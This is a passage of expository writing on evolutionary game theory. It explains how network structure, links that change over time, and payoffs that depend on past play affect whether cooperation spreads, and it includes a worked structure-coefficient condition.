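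Joshua Plotkin and colleagues studied this conflict more generally in *Nature*. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, they found that cooperation tends to benefit well-connected people most, and that the rule for dividing joint gains affects both how readily people cooperate and how unequal the results are. Plotkin concludes that a society can promote cooperation by concentrating wealth. In the example of the joined stars, the better-paid hubs also have the most neighbours to copy them, so paying them more gives payoffs more influence over which strategy spreads. A fixation probability does not measure how the gains are distributed afterwards.

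### Networks that change

People also gain and lose contacts. If links change much faster than strategies spread, clusters of cooperators cannot form. Suppose a regular network without triangles rearranges all its links at random after every time step. Any two individuals are then equally related on average, whatever their current distance. Random walks of one or three steps always end at somebody other than the starting individual, so t₁ and t₃ are equal and the benefit has no effect. Selection therefore opposes cooperation for any b, as it does on a single star.

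Slower changes to a network can help cooperation. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation*, studied temporal networks, in which different subnetworks are active at different times. They found that unequal numbers of neighbours can promote cooperation on these networks, although earlier work on static networks had suggested that such inequality hinders it. They confirmed the result on data from real networks. Their explanation is that highly unequal subnetworks shorten the fixation time, which is the time a single cooperator needs to convert the whole population.

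Coalescence times show how large the difference in speed can be. In a regular network of 100 individuals, the lineages of two neighbours meet after 99 births on average. On a star of the same size, a leaf and the hub share an ancestor after about three births, because nearly all ancestry passes through the hub. A strategy can therefore spread through a star before the links change, whereas on a regular network it may still be a scattered minority. Because defectors also spread faster, speed helps cooperation only if the next subnetwork gives an advantage to cooperators who are already common or clustered. The theorem of McAvoy and Allen can evaluate the stage on that subnetwork separately, because it applies to any starting arrangement, but it assumes that the network then stays fixed until one strategy has taken over.

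### Games that change with play

The value of cooperation can also change. When the game varies independently of what people do, as in the 2026 model by Pi and colleagues, only the average payoffs matter under weak selection. In stochastic games, the players' actions can determine which game they play next. For example, two people who have maintained a shared field may have more to gain from working together the following year. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* lists stochastic games among recent extensions of the coalescence method.

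A simple version follows from the structure coefficient. Let the benefit of cooperating be b₁ between two neighbours who both cooperated in the previous round, and b₂ otherwise. If strategies change much more slowly than the game, nearly all rounds have the payoffs R = b₁ − c, S = −c, T = b₂ and P = 0. For the death-birth rule on a large regular network, the condition σR + S > T + σP becomes

(k + 1)b₁ − (k − 1)b₂ > 2kc.

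If b₁ and b₂ are equal, this condition becomes b/c > k. With four neighbours and b₂ = 3c, b₁ must exceed only 3.4c, or 3.48c under the stricter comparison with neutrality. Suppose the benefit is 3.5c after mutual cooperation and 3c otherwise. Selection would oppose cooperation if the benefit were always 3.5c or always 3c, since both are below 4c, but it favours cooperation when the benefit depends on past play. Each encounter is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a defector facing a cooperator earns 3c while two cooperators earn 2.5c each.

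The small bonus has a large effect because only cooperators who meet other cooperators receive it, and on a network they meet each other more often than they would by chance. If the benefit responded more slowly than strategies spread, new clusters of cooperators would still be playing for a benefit of 3c, and this advantage would disappear.
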